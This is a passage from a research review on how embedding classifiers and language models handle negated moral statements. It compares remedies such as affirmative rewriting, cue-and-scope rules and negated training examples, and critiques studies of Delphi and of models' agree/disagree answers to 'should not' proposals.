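The method works less well if polarity is spread over many coordinates that also carry other information, because stretching them stretches that information too.

For a moral classifier that uses logistic regression, the adapter can add very little. If it multiplies coordinate hᵢ by wᵢ and the classifier multiplies the result by aᵢ, the contribution to the score is aᵢwᵢhᵢ, which a classifier without the adapter can produce by using the weight aᵢwᵢ. The only possible benefit comes from logistic regression's penalty on large weights, which favours coordinates that are already large. That might help with a few hundred vignettes, but it can't make a linear classifier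 reverse verdicts if the encoder hasn't combined the negation with the act. The sentiment head that Moghadasi trained on frozen embeddings is more flexible, since a small network can form such combinations.

### Predicting whether the next sentence contains a negation

Tan and Blanco (September 2026) trained models on a different task, next-sentence polarity prediction. The model is given one sentence and predicts whether the next one in the same article contains a negation. For example, "The big gate was locked from the outside" is followed by "She did not manage to open it". To predict this, the model has to learn what kinds of situation lead a writer to deny something. Their corpus, NegCue, has more than 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia, half of them followed by a negation. The negations are divided equally between single words, phrases and words with a negative affix, such as "uncomfortable".

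After this further training, Tan and Blanco trained the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Further training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-large, phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 54.1% | 52.9% |
| Polarity prediction, single words such as "not" | 48.3% | 65.2% | 64.9% |
| Polarity prediction, phrases such as "no longer" | 48.9% | 65.4% | 63.5% |
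| Polarity prediction, affixes such as "un-" | 50.1% | 68.0% | 67.7% |

Training on examples with affixes helped most, and training on "not" and other single words helped least. Tan and Blanco suggest that this is because the models already handled single words fairly well and because the affixal examples are more varied, with 167 cues. They repeated the training with six cues of each kind and equal numbers of examples to separate these explanations. The advantage of affixes over single words grew from 1.8 to 3.6 points for BERT but shrank from 2.8 to 0.3 points for RoBERTa, so most of the advantage for RoBERTa may have come from variety.

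RoBERTa's 14-point headline gain also overstates the effect of training on negation. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained the models on affirmative text, with the ordinary task of predicting whether one sentence follows another. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 54.1 to 63.9 per cent, so only about 4 of the 14 points can be credited to negation. Tan and Blanco conclude that the control training made performance worse, which is true of BERT and the two Llama models they tested but not of RoBERTa. On three of the other four benchmarks, affixes were not the best choice for RoBERTa, and on one of these they reduced its accuracy from 64.4 to 61.7 per cent.

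The last column of the table is relevant to "holding back", the phrase that Xie and colleagues' classifier misjudged. On questions about negating phrases, RoBERTa did better after training on affixes than after training on phrases. What a model learns from some cues can carry over to others, so an encoder might improve on "holding back" without seeing it labelled as a negation. The BERT results support this less, since accuracy on the same questions rose by only 3 points. "Holding back" is also harder than "no longer", because the reader has to supply the act that didn't take place. Because Tan and Blanco adjusted all the models' weights again on CondaQA, their results don't show how much better a frozen encoder would be.

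### Training on moral labels

Park and colleagues applied contrastive training to moral text in 2024, but chose the triples by moral label, not by negation. For a tweet that people had labelled with harm and betrayal, the positive example was another tweet with the same two labels. For half of the training data, the negative example came from the opposite categories, care and loyalty. For the other half, it came from other foundations, such as cheating and purity.

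In a plot of the embeddings, virtues and vices occupied separate regions only when Park and colleagues trained the encoder with labels. When they trained it without labels, using slightly altered embeddings of the same tweet as positives and random tweets as negatives, the plot showed no recognisable moral clusters.

A moral classifier needs to separate good from bad conduct, which the loss for negated sentences doesn't train the encoder to do. But the tweets in a triple can be about entirely different events, so the encoder can separate them by words such as "protect" and "abuse" without attending to "not". Park and colleagues' evaluation would not have revealed this weakness. They plotted the embeddings, compared average similarities between categories, repeated both steps on held-out tweets, and checked whether words from a moral dictionary formed sensible clusters. None of these steps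 isolates negated text, and the dictionary check used only single words, so it couldn't include negated phrases.

The two approaches could be combined. A triple might have "Offering service to someone in shabby clothes" as its anchor, "Attending to a badly dressed customer" as the positive and "Not offering service to someone in shabby clothes" as the negative. Another could use the negated sentence as its anchor and "Turning away a badly dressed customer" as the positive, so that the encoder also learned which sentences the negated one should be close to. People would have to judge each sentence first, because a sentence and its negation should be closer together when the verdict stays neutral than when it changes from good to bad.

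### No test on negated moral statements

None of these papers reports a test on negated moral statements. Anschütz and colleagues come closest, testing on a dataset of toxic online comments, where logistic regression was 60.9 per cent accurate with MPNet embeddings and 66.2 per cent with NegMPNet embeddings. They don't report separate results for comments that contain a negation, and recognising a toxic comment is a different task from judging an omission.

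Both retrained encoders are public, so a direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could fit the same logistic regression to embeddings of the same vignettes from MPNet, NegMPNet and HedgeMPNet, then compare the three encoders on negated good acts and negated bad acts separately. If the retrained encoders did better on one group and worse on the other, they would probably have learned a stronger signal for "not" without combining it with the act. An improvement on both groups would be the first evidence that this kind of training helps predict moral verdicts.

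## Changing the text, the training examples or the classifier

Retraining an encoder on negated sentences takes tens of thousands of examples and can make it worse at other tasks. Several less demanding remedies don't change its pretraining. A developer can reword a vignette before encoding it, correct the label afterwards with a rule, add negated vignettes to the training data, or choose a classifier that can combine features. Most of the evidence comes from film reviews, encyclopaedia text and factual inference. The exception is Delphi, a system trained on more than a million moral judgements.

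### Rewriting negated text in affirmative terms

If a classifier mishandles "not", one solution is to remove the word and keep the meaning, for example by turning "The shop was not open" into "The shop was closed". Hossain and Blanco (2022), in *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding*, call the second sentence an affirmative interpretation of the first. To train a program to write such sentences, they needed many examples, which they obtained from translations:

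1. They collected 14.6 million English sentences with their Norwegian or Spanish translations.
2. They kept the pairs in which only one of the two sentences contained a negation.
3. They translated the foreign sentence back into English and discarded the pair if this added or removed a negation.

This left 153,273 pairs of English sentences that should mean the same, one with a negation and one without. Hossain and Blanco checked 100 pairs by hand and found 78 correct. In some of the incorrect pairs, the supposedly affirmative sentence contained a negation their program had missed, such as "illegal". In others, the translation had lost the "not", so the sentences had opposite meanings.

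They used the pairs to train T5, a text-generating model from Google, to rewrite negated sentences. They then trained RoBERTa to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. When a sentence contained a negation, they gave RoBERTa both the original and the rewrite. The scores below are out of 100.

| Film-review sentences | Original only | Original and rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| No negation | 94.0 | 94.7 |
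| Negation that makes no difference to the label | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| Negation that changes the label | 86.0 | 89.8 |

The gain is largest where negation matters most, but the score also rose for sentences without negation, which RoBERTa should have received unchanged. Hossain and Blanco suspect that their cue detector misrouted some sentences. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain a difference of this size.

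Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, tested the method on CondaQA, the set of questions about negated passages. Adding an affirmative rewrite of the negated sentence raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent. Repeating the negated sentence instead gave 65.2 per cent, and adding an ordinary paraphrase gave 65.7, so removing the negation probably accounts for less than 2.2 points of the gain.

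Training length had a much larger effect. CondaQA reports 54.1 per cent for the same model after ten passes through the data, while Rezaei and Blanco got 64.9 per cent after 18. Tan and Blanco also give 54.1 per cent as RoBERTa's accuracy before their polarity training, so longer training on the questions might have produced some of the improvement they measured.

Rezaei and Blanco also examined 100 rewrites from each of three sources.

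| Source of the rewrite | Still contains a negation | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on Hossain and Blanco's pairs | 23% | 64% |
| General paraphraser, choosing a version without a negation | 46% | 83% |
| General paraphraser, taking its first version | 60% | 90% |

The sources that removed more negations also changed the meaning more often. Some rewrites dropped the negated word, so that "the unpopular central government" became "the central government". In a moral vignette, dropping "Not" from "Not offering service" would cause the mistake the rewrite was meant to prevent. Keeping the original text alongside the rewrite, as both papers do, partly protects the classifier from such errors. The program also has to rewrite every new vignette. When Rezaei and Blanco trained RoBERTa with rewrites but tested it without them, accuracy fell to between 60.6 and 63.6 per cent, depending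 on the source of the rewrites.

Even a fluent rewrite can change the moral content.

| Original | Rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Not offering service to a badly dressed customer | Refusing service to a badly dressed customer | The customer now seems to have asked, and somebody decided against it |
| Being unable to help | Failing to help | An excuse becomes a shortcoming |
| Not insulting a colleague | Being polite to a colleague | Neutral conduct becomes good conduct |
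| Not killing his uncle | Sparing his uncle | He now seems to have considered killing him |

The second row resembles a rewrite that Rezaei and Blanco list as helpful, which changed "were unable to retain" to "failed to retain" in a sentence about leagues and their players. The third resembles a rewrite by Hossain and Blanco's program, which turned "It is not a bad film" into "It is a good movie". These changes do little harm in an encyclopaedia question or a film review, but a moral verdict can depend on such differences.

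For the vignette about service, the stronger wording would probably help, because the correct label is "uncharitable" either way. But in general, a classifier that receives "refusing" in place of "not offering" may judge omissions too harshly. "Refuse" is on the list of negation cues that Rezaei and Blanco used, so using their method would mean finding a phrase like "turning away" instead.

### Finding the cue and applying a rule

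Doctors' notes often mention conditions that a patient doesn't have, as in "denies chest pain". Chapman and colleagues wrote NegEx in 2001 to stop programs from recording such conditions as diagnoses. It marks a medical term as absent if the term lies within about five words of a phrase on a list of negation cues. A second list contains phrases that only look like negations of a condition, such as "no increase".

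A version for moral judgement would need more steps, because knowing that someone did not do something does not settle whether they acted rightly or wrongly. It would find the negation cue, check that it applies to the act being judged, remove it, classify the remaining text and then adjust the label.

In the vignette about service, the five words after "Not" are "offering service to someone who". They include the offer but not "dressed", which is negated by "isn't". If the classifier labels the sentence without "Not" as charitable, reversing the label correctly gives "uncharitable".

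The fixed window works here partly by luck. In "Mocking a boy who could not swim and pushing him in", the five words after "not" include "pushing", so the program would treat the push as something that didn't happen. To avoid this, the program has to identify the scope from the grammar. Hossain and Blanco's detector scored about 92 out of 100 at finding English cues, but marking the scope is harder. They also point out that there is little evidence that marking scope helps with other language tasks. The study they cite in its favour dealt with sentiment in Spanish and didn't use modern neural networks.

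For "Holding back snide comments you have for a team member", the program would find no cue and leave the wrong label, "unfriendly", in place. A developer could add "holding back" to the list, but this would cause new errors. In "Holding back a child who is about to run into the road", the phrase describes a rescue, and removing it would leave no act to classify.

Handling double negation also requires judging what each cue negates. "Not failing to offer service" needs two reversals because both cues affect whether service is offered, whereas the original vignette needs one.

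The final step is still the weakest, because no fixed reversal works for both helping and insulting. The detector could still be useful without a reversal, for example to send negated vignettes to a human reader or to give the classifier an extra feature.

### Adding negated examples to the training data

Delphi learned from more moral examples than any other system discussed here. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi by training an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers. About 478,000 of these examples are moral statements that Delphi must accept or reject.

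A partly automatic procedure produced many of the statements that Delphi was trained to reject. It replaced the verdict in a rule, for example changing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". Delphi learned to answer "no, it is kind". The next table shows which combinations this procedure covers.

| | Protecting the feelings of others | Not protecting the feelings of others |
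|---|---|---|
| "It is kind" | Original statement: accept | Not covered |
| "It is rude" | Altered statement: reject | Not covered |

The procedure negates the verdict but leaves the act unchanged. A model can learn to reject "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" from the mismatch between "rude" and "protect", without learning anything about "not protecting". Adding hundreds of thousands of such statements therefore may not improve its judgement of omissions.

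Delphi did encounter some negated acts written by people. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), includes examples such as "Not giving up a bus seat". Their labels come from human judgement instead of a rule, and much of the collection allows a neutral label for matters of personal discretion. Delphi matched the workers' labels for 92.8 per cent of unseen examples, but this figure covers every kind of example, so it doesn't measure how well Delphi handled the negated ones.

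### How Delphi answered negated statements

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, independently examined Delphi through its public website, using questionnaires designed to measure people's moral values. In early trials with one questionnaire, Delphi accepted all the original statements and rejected almost all their direct negations, such as "I am not proud of my country's history". The word "not" evidently affected its answers. But since Delphi accepted every original, these answers don't show whether it understood the negation or rejected any statement containing one.

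Another questionnaire provides a better test. Delphi labelled torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb as wrong, but gave the neutral label to not torturing the person, with the comment "It's expected." A rule that reversed the label of a negated sentence would have produced "good", and a tendency to reject negations would have produced "bad". Delphi gave the neutral label to most of the versions that described inaction, which is close to how people judge many omissions.

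Delphi did not label every unusual case "neutral". When Fraser and colleagues gave it the 16 harmless but odd scenarios from Clifford and colleagues, it called 11 of them wrong and none neutral. This makes it less likely that Delphi used the neutral label for any sentence that was hard to classify. It may still have associated the label with inaction in general, whatever was at stake. The questionnaire on torture has only nine statements, too few to show whether it did.

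Rewording could also produce contradictions. Delphi rejected both the statement that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to the traditions of society and the statement that such an action "may be wrong", although one of these must be true. Fraser and colleagues averaged over several wordings to reduce the influence of such inconsistencies. This makes sense for measuring values but hides errors in handling negation.

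More examples of the same kind might not solve the problem. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that Delphi receives short descriptions without the context that can change a moral judgement. Missing context is a particular problem for omissions, because blame for not acting depends on what the person was obliged to do. If the text leaves out that obligation, the label reflects what annotators assumed about it.

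### Editing examples so that the label changes

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of existing training examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced a well-known version in 2020, in which people changed film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did worse on the edited ones, and those trained only on the edited reviews did worse on the originals. Classifiers trained on both did well on both.

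Later tests were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman reported in 2020 that models trained on edited natural language inference examples generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of unedited data. Joshi and He found in 2022 that the benefit depends on how varied the edits are, because a model can learn to rely on the features the editors changed and neglect others. A classifier trained on a moral dataset in which every edit inserted "not" would probably still have trouble with phrases like "holding back".

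Hossain and Blanco tried a related form of augmentation for inference. Each of their pairs yields two new training examples, because each sentence entails the other. Adding these 306,546 examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on test items with negation from 62.5 to 78.1 per cent on one dataset, but only from 51.9 to 54.9 and from 66.7 to 67.9 per cent on the other two. Accuracy on the ordinary test items changed by less than two percentage points on all three datasets.

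Kaushik and colleagues asked for edits that reversed the label, but an editor of moral vignettes should insert the negation first and then let other people judge the result. The new examples should include both good and bad acts left undone.

Balanced examples may still not be enough for a linear classifier. If the encoder hasn't combined the negation with what it negates, as seemed to be true of RoBERTa, the classifier has to combine them.

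### Letting the classifier combine features

The earlier proof showed that the product of the act's value and its negation is enough to reverse a verdict, but a developer has to choose which products of coordinates to include. The smaller BERT's embeddings have 768 coordinates, which form 294,528 pairs. One round of training on the Chadwick behaviours has 400 vignettes, far too few to fit a separate weight for each pair.

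A cue detector makes the problem smaller. Let n be 1 if the negation applies to the act being judged and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier can then use

score = w · h + n(u · h) + c·n + b

The classifier applies weights w to the embeddings of affirmative vignettes and w + u to those of negated ones, so it can classify the two kinds differently. But u adds 768 weights for each category, and these can be estimated only from the negated vignettes, which number 20 if one vignette in twenty is negated.

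The smallest version first removes the cue and computes a score v for the act itself, from bad to good. It then calculates

score = a·v + c·n + d·v·n + b

This has only four weights, so a few dozen negated vignettes might be enough to estimate them, and the detector that supplies n can learn from non-moral text. But the rule is crude, because two acts with the same v always get the same verdict when left undone, even if one was a duty and the other a favour. The method also depends on finding the negation cue, so it can't help with a phrase like "holding back" if that phrase isn't on the list of cues.

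A hidden layer lets the classifier learn its own combinations of its inputs. With 50 hidden units and ten categories, the network has 38,960 weights, compared with 7,690 for logistic regression. Even logistic regression has enough weights to memorise 400 vignettes, and the larger network can more easily fit chance patterns in the data. Singh and colleagues' network did fairly well with 2,000 examples on a task with two labels, so a classifier for ten moral categories would probably need more than that.

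Full fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights, about 110 million of them in the smaller BERT, so the encoder itself can learn to combine the act and the negation. Large models sometimes need few examples for this. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with 0.1 per cent of its training examples, or roughly 1,400. However, the underlying model had already learned to answer common-sense questions, and the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples.

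Jiang and colleagues also found that variety can matter more than quantity. Training on a mixture of simple acts and acts with added context gave 89.7 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent for a set seven times as large that contained only simple acts. The added context was like that in "speaking loudly in a library", so the experiment doesn't show how much variety in negation would help.

Developers usually guard against overfitting by stopping training when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improves. A developer with 400 vignettes might hold out 40. If one in twenty vignettes is negated, the held-out set would contain only two negated ones, and the decision to stop would depend almost entirely on affirmative vignettes. A developer who cares about negation needs a held-out set with many more negated acts, even if the training set stays small.

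### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Data needed | Negation cues covered | Evidence on moral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative rewriting | About 150,000 general sentence pairs in the main experiments; no moral labels | Words, phrases and affixes, if the rewriter recognises them | No known test |
| Cue, scope and a rule | A list of cues or text with marked negations; no moral labels | Those on the list or in the marked text | No known test |
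| Negated training examples | New human judgements of both good and bad acts left undone | Mainly those in the examples | Delphi's questionnaire answers, without a controlled test |
| Four-weight product rule | A detector and perhaps a few dozen negated vignettes | Those the detector finds | No known test |
| Hidden layer | Probably thousands of labelled vignettes | Those in the examples, if the embedding records them | No known test on negated acts |
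| Full fine-tuning | About 1,400 examples for good overall accuracy in Delphi's case; probably more for smaller models | Those in the examples, and perhaps others from pretraining | Delphi's questionnaire answers, without a controlled test |

Delphi appears twice because it was fully fine-tuned and its training set included some negated acts. Its neutral verdict on not torturing somebody could come from either of these, or from what the underlying model had already learned. Separating these causes would require training the same model with and without the negated acts and comparing the two versions' verdicts on omissions.

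## Whether language models that answer in words do better

Someone who wants a moral verdict today is more likely to ask a chatbot than to train a classifier on embeddings. A generative language model, which writes its answer one token at a time, avoids two limits of the embedding classifier. It doesn't have to compress the vignette into one vector before processing the question, because it can use all the earlier tokens at every step. Its layers can also combine a "not" with an act before the last step, which is still a weighted sum of one vector's coordinates. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it can use its intermediate conclusions in the answer.

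Language models that answer in words still sometimes misread negation, as Yoon and colleagues found with factual questions. The wording of the question can also change their answers, a source of error that logistic regression doesn't have. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) report that moral judgements shifted when they changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A model may therefore judge a negated proposal wrongly because it misreads the "not" or because of how the question presents the possible answers.

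### Agreeing with "should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun tested 16 language models on 14 ethical dilemmas. In one of them, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just done a job for a store that would be easy to rob. Each model read the dilemma with a proposal, such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and had to answer "agree" or "disagree". Two longer proposals also mentioned saving the daughter. Each model answered each of the four proposals 30 times per dilemma, for a total of 26,880 decisions.

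The raw answers aren't comparable, because agreeing with "should not rob" means opposing the robbery. Elkins and Chun therefore convert every answer into endorsement of the act. If p is the share of "agree" answers, endorsement is p for an affirmative proposal and 1 − p for a negated one. The Negation Sensitivity Index for a dilemma is then

NSI = (highest endorsement across the four proposals) − (lowest endorsement)

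It is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if the wording changes endorsement from never to always. One example is the combined answers of the eight US commercial models to the robbery dilemma.

| Proposal | "Agree" | Endorsement of the robbery |
|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 40% | 40% |
| He should not rob the store | 2% | 98% |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | 44% | 44% |
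| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | 100% | 0% |

The index here is 0.98 − 0 = 0.98. (Elkins and Chun calculate it for each model separately and average over the dilemmas.)

Chance alone pushes the index above zero. With 30 answers per proposal, a perfectly stable model that endorsed an act half the time would show a gap of about 0.19 between its highest and lowest endorsement rates. Elkins and Chun simulate this effect and subtract it, which lowers the score of Google's Gemini-3-Flash from 0.18 to 0.07.

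More seriously, the index measures more than negation. The longer proposals add a goal and a condition, and a model could reject the last one because the father might find another way to save his daughter. Only a comparison of the first two proposals isolates the effect of "not".

### Large swings in small models

The next table gives the average endorsement over all 14 dilemmas. The small open models have 1 to 4 billion weights, and anyone can download them.

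| Proposal | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| Should not do it | 21% | 34% | 77% |
| Goal, even if it means doing it | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| Not the goal, if it means doing it | 44% | 57% | 100% |

Adding "not" to the proposal raised endorsement of the act by 53 percentage points among the small open models and by 9 points among the US models, but lowered it by 16 points among the Chinese models. Agreement between pairs of models fell from 73 per cent on "should" to 59 per cent on "should not", partly because the small models had moved so far from the rest.

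Larger, more expensive models aren't necessarily more stable. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, had an index of 0.71, worse than one of the four small open models, while GPT-5.1's was 0.18.

Reasoning before answering may help. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons first scored 0.20 and the version that doesn't scored 0.47, a reduction of 57 per cent. But this compares only one pair of models, which may also differ in other ways. There seems to be no published test of this kind on models released since mid-2026.

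A model with a perfect score could still have the original problem of misjudging omissions such as "Not offering service", because "He should not rob the store" negates the verdict rather than the conduct. The altered statements in Delphi's training data do the same.

### What people found when they read the explanations

Each model also had to explain its decision. Two people classified the stance of 198 of these responses, a sample chosen to over-represent negated proposals. The agree-or-disagree measure had counted 102 of the responses as endorsing the act, but the human readers classified 39 of those (38 per cent) as not endorsing it.

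"Should" and "should not" can both be false, so a model that rejects a prohibition may consider the act merely permissible. Only one of the 39 responses took that position. In 25, the explanation opposed the act that the decision had supposedly endorsed, and the rest were undecided or refused to judge. The logical objection therefore explains very little here, although having to choose between "agree" and "disagree" may have discouraged models from calling an act permissible.

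The small open models produced 21 of the 26 outright contradictions between decision and explanation. Such a model might disagree with the statement that the repairman should not rob the store, then explain that robbery is wrong.

When the three groups are weighted by their number of models, the automatic measure shows endorsement rising from about 28 to 42 per cent when "not" is added. In the human classification, adjusted for unequal sampling, endorsement falls from 34 to 26 per cent. The human sample is small, but it suggests that the instability is largely in the choice between "agree" and "disagree", and much less in the moral position the model then defends. The format probably contributes, because it asks for the decision before the explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage has to choose before it can reason in writing.

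Elkins and Chun also tried to replace the human readers with a language model. GPT-4o-mini matched their classification 81 per cent of the time but never labelled a response as undecided or a refusal. Scoring responses this way would hide the ones that a forced choice misrepresents.

### Two papers, largely one experiment

A second paper, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), tested 23 models and found similar results, with an average swing of 0.81 for small open models and 0.36 for each of the two groups of commercial models. The two papers should count as one body of evidence, because they share their authors, the 14 dilemmas, the four proposals, the printed prompt and the number of answers per proposal. Fifteen of the 16 models in the first audit are also in the second, often with nearly the same score. Both papers also report that wording had a statistically significant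 effect in 61.9 per cent of combinations of model and dilemma, though one covers 224 combinations and the other 322.

Differences between the papers cast doubt on individual figures. For the eight US models to average 98 per cent endorsement of the robbery on one proposal and 0 per cent on another, every one of them must have swung by more than 80 points. Yet *Syntactic Framing Fragility* reports a swing of zero for GPT-5.1 on the financial dilemmas, which include the robbery. The robbery figures illustrate how the index works but are a poor guide to any particular model.

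The second paper also reports more mixed results for reasoning. Reasoning helped other model families less than it helped Grok, and it made the answers to some dilemmas less stable.

### Misreading "not" or leaning towards one answer

A model that misreads nothing can still give contradictory answers on "should" and "should not" because it is biased toward one of the two answers. The table shows the answers that different faults would produce for one good act and one bad act.

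| Behaviour | She should help him | She should not help him | She should insult him | She should not insult him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Ignores "not" | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Always agrees | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Always disagrees | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Disagrees whenever it sees "not" | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

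Three of the four faults look identical when all the acts are bad. This matters because the dilemmas mostly propose dubious acts, such as robbing a store, planting evidence or cheating in an exam.

Elkins and Chun look for such patterns by adding the rate of agreement with "should" to the rate of agreement with "should not" and subtracting 1. A coherent model scores 0. The US models scored −0.08, the Chinese models +0.16 and the small open models −0.54. Elkins and Chun attribute the small models' score to blindness to negation. These models agreed with both forms about equally often (24 and 23 per cent), which could result either from ignoring "not" or from a general preference for "disagree".

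Results on individual dilemmas count against the simple explanation that the small models ignore "not". In the robbery dilemma, they agreed with "should" 52 per cent of the time and never agreed with "should not". Had they ignored "not", the two rates would have been equal. In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models endorsed firing every time under both forms, and Elkins and Chun say that they ignored the negation. But disagreeing with "should not fire" counted as endorsing firing, so the models always agreed with "should fire" and always disagreed with "should not fire", which is coherent. Had they ignored "not", they would have agreed with both statements, and endorsement on the second form would have been zero.

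Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no" in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (also circulated as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*). They first put 22 dilemmas to a range of models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This exaggerates omission bias, the human leniency towards harmful omissions. A model can have this bias even if it interprets every "not" correctly.

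In a second study with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question changed their decision even though the physical act stayed the same. People did not show this tendency.

A preference for answering "no" is easy to confuse with omission bias, because "no" to "Should she act?" also favours inaction. Asking the reverse question as well separates the two. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Should she act?" 20 per cent of the time and "no" to "Should she refrain?" 60 per cent of the time. If the preference for "no" lowers the first figure and raises the second by the same amount, the model's real willingness to act is the average, 40 per cent, and the preference shifts each figure by 20 points. Asking only the first question would overstate the omission bias by 20 points.

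This correction works only if the model interprets the reverse question correctly. If a model ignores the negation, the average is always 50 per cent, however the model rates the act. The small open models in the audit average 50.5 per cent, so their average is not a reliable measure of their moral judgements.

The preference may also be for disagreement rather than for a particular word. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. One form offered two options, A and B, and others asked "Do you agree …?" or "Do you disagree …?" about option A. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The published counts of GPT-4o's answers to 3,394 questions suggest otherwise.

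| Form of the question | Answer that amounts to choosing A | Times given |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | 2,129 |
| Do you agree that A? | Yes | 1,417 |
| Do you disagree that A? | No | 1,476 |

If the model were biased towards the word "no", the last figure should be higher than 2,129, but it is much lower. Braun finds an increase because he compares it with the 1,265 times the model chose B, although "no" to this question means A. In all five models, both the "agree" and "disagree" forms reduced the number of answers equivalent to A. That looks more like a tendency not to accept whatever statement the question contains. GPT-4o's totals for the two forms are also nearly equal, so there is no sign here that it missed the "dis-" in "disagree". The texts were legal, not moral, and the German and Polish questions showed no consistent pattern.

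Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, goes further and attributes the bias in moral verdicts to the presentation of the question, not to any change in moral judgement. The paper summarises the effect with the formula

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The natural reading is that θ is the model's leaning on the dilemma and that the framing adds or subtracts m. The last quantity, s, sets how decisively the model turns its leaning into an answer. With m = 1 and s = 1, a slight leaning of θ = 0.5 gives probabilities of 82 or 38 per cent depending on the framing, so the likelier verdict reverses. A strong leaning of θ = 3 gives 98 or 88 per cent, and the verdict stands.

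If the formula is right, framing would reverse verdicts on everyday conduct less often than results from dilemmas suggest, because most people and most models lean strongly one way on everyday conduct. The formula also implies that a test should vary the order and wording of the answers as well as the presence of "not". Elkins and Chun's prompt always lists "agree" before "disagree", so their results can't separate the effects of order and negation.

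### Negated demands in running text

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on ordinary German prose from sources such as newspapers, parliamentary debates and Wikipedia discussions. The models were asked whether each passage was a moralisation, that is, whether it appealed to a moral value to support a demand. An example is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals". The demand can also be negated, as in a claim that there is no need to make amends.

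Becker and colleagues report that models often overlooked negated demands. They base this on reading the errors, give no count, and elsewhere list negated demands among the less frequent causes of error. Five models each judged 150 passages with seven prompts, making 5,250 decisions. Only 85 of these were misses, where most of the human readers had recognised a moralisation and the model had not, while 729 were false alarms. Overlooked negated demands would be among the misses, so they can explain only a small part of the errors.

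A model that misses a passage may still have interpreted the negation correctly. It may have identified that the writer saw no need to make amends, but not classified that as a demand.
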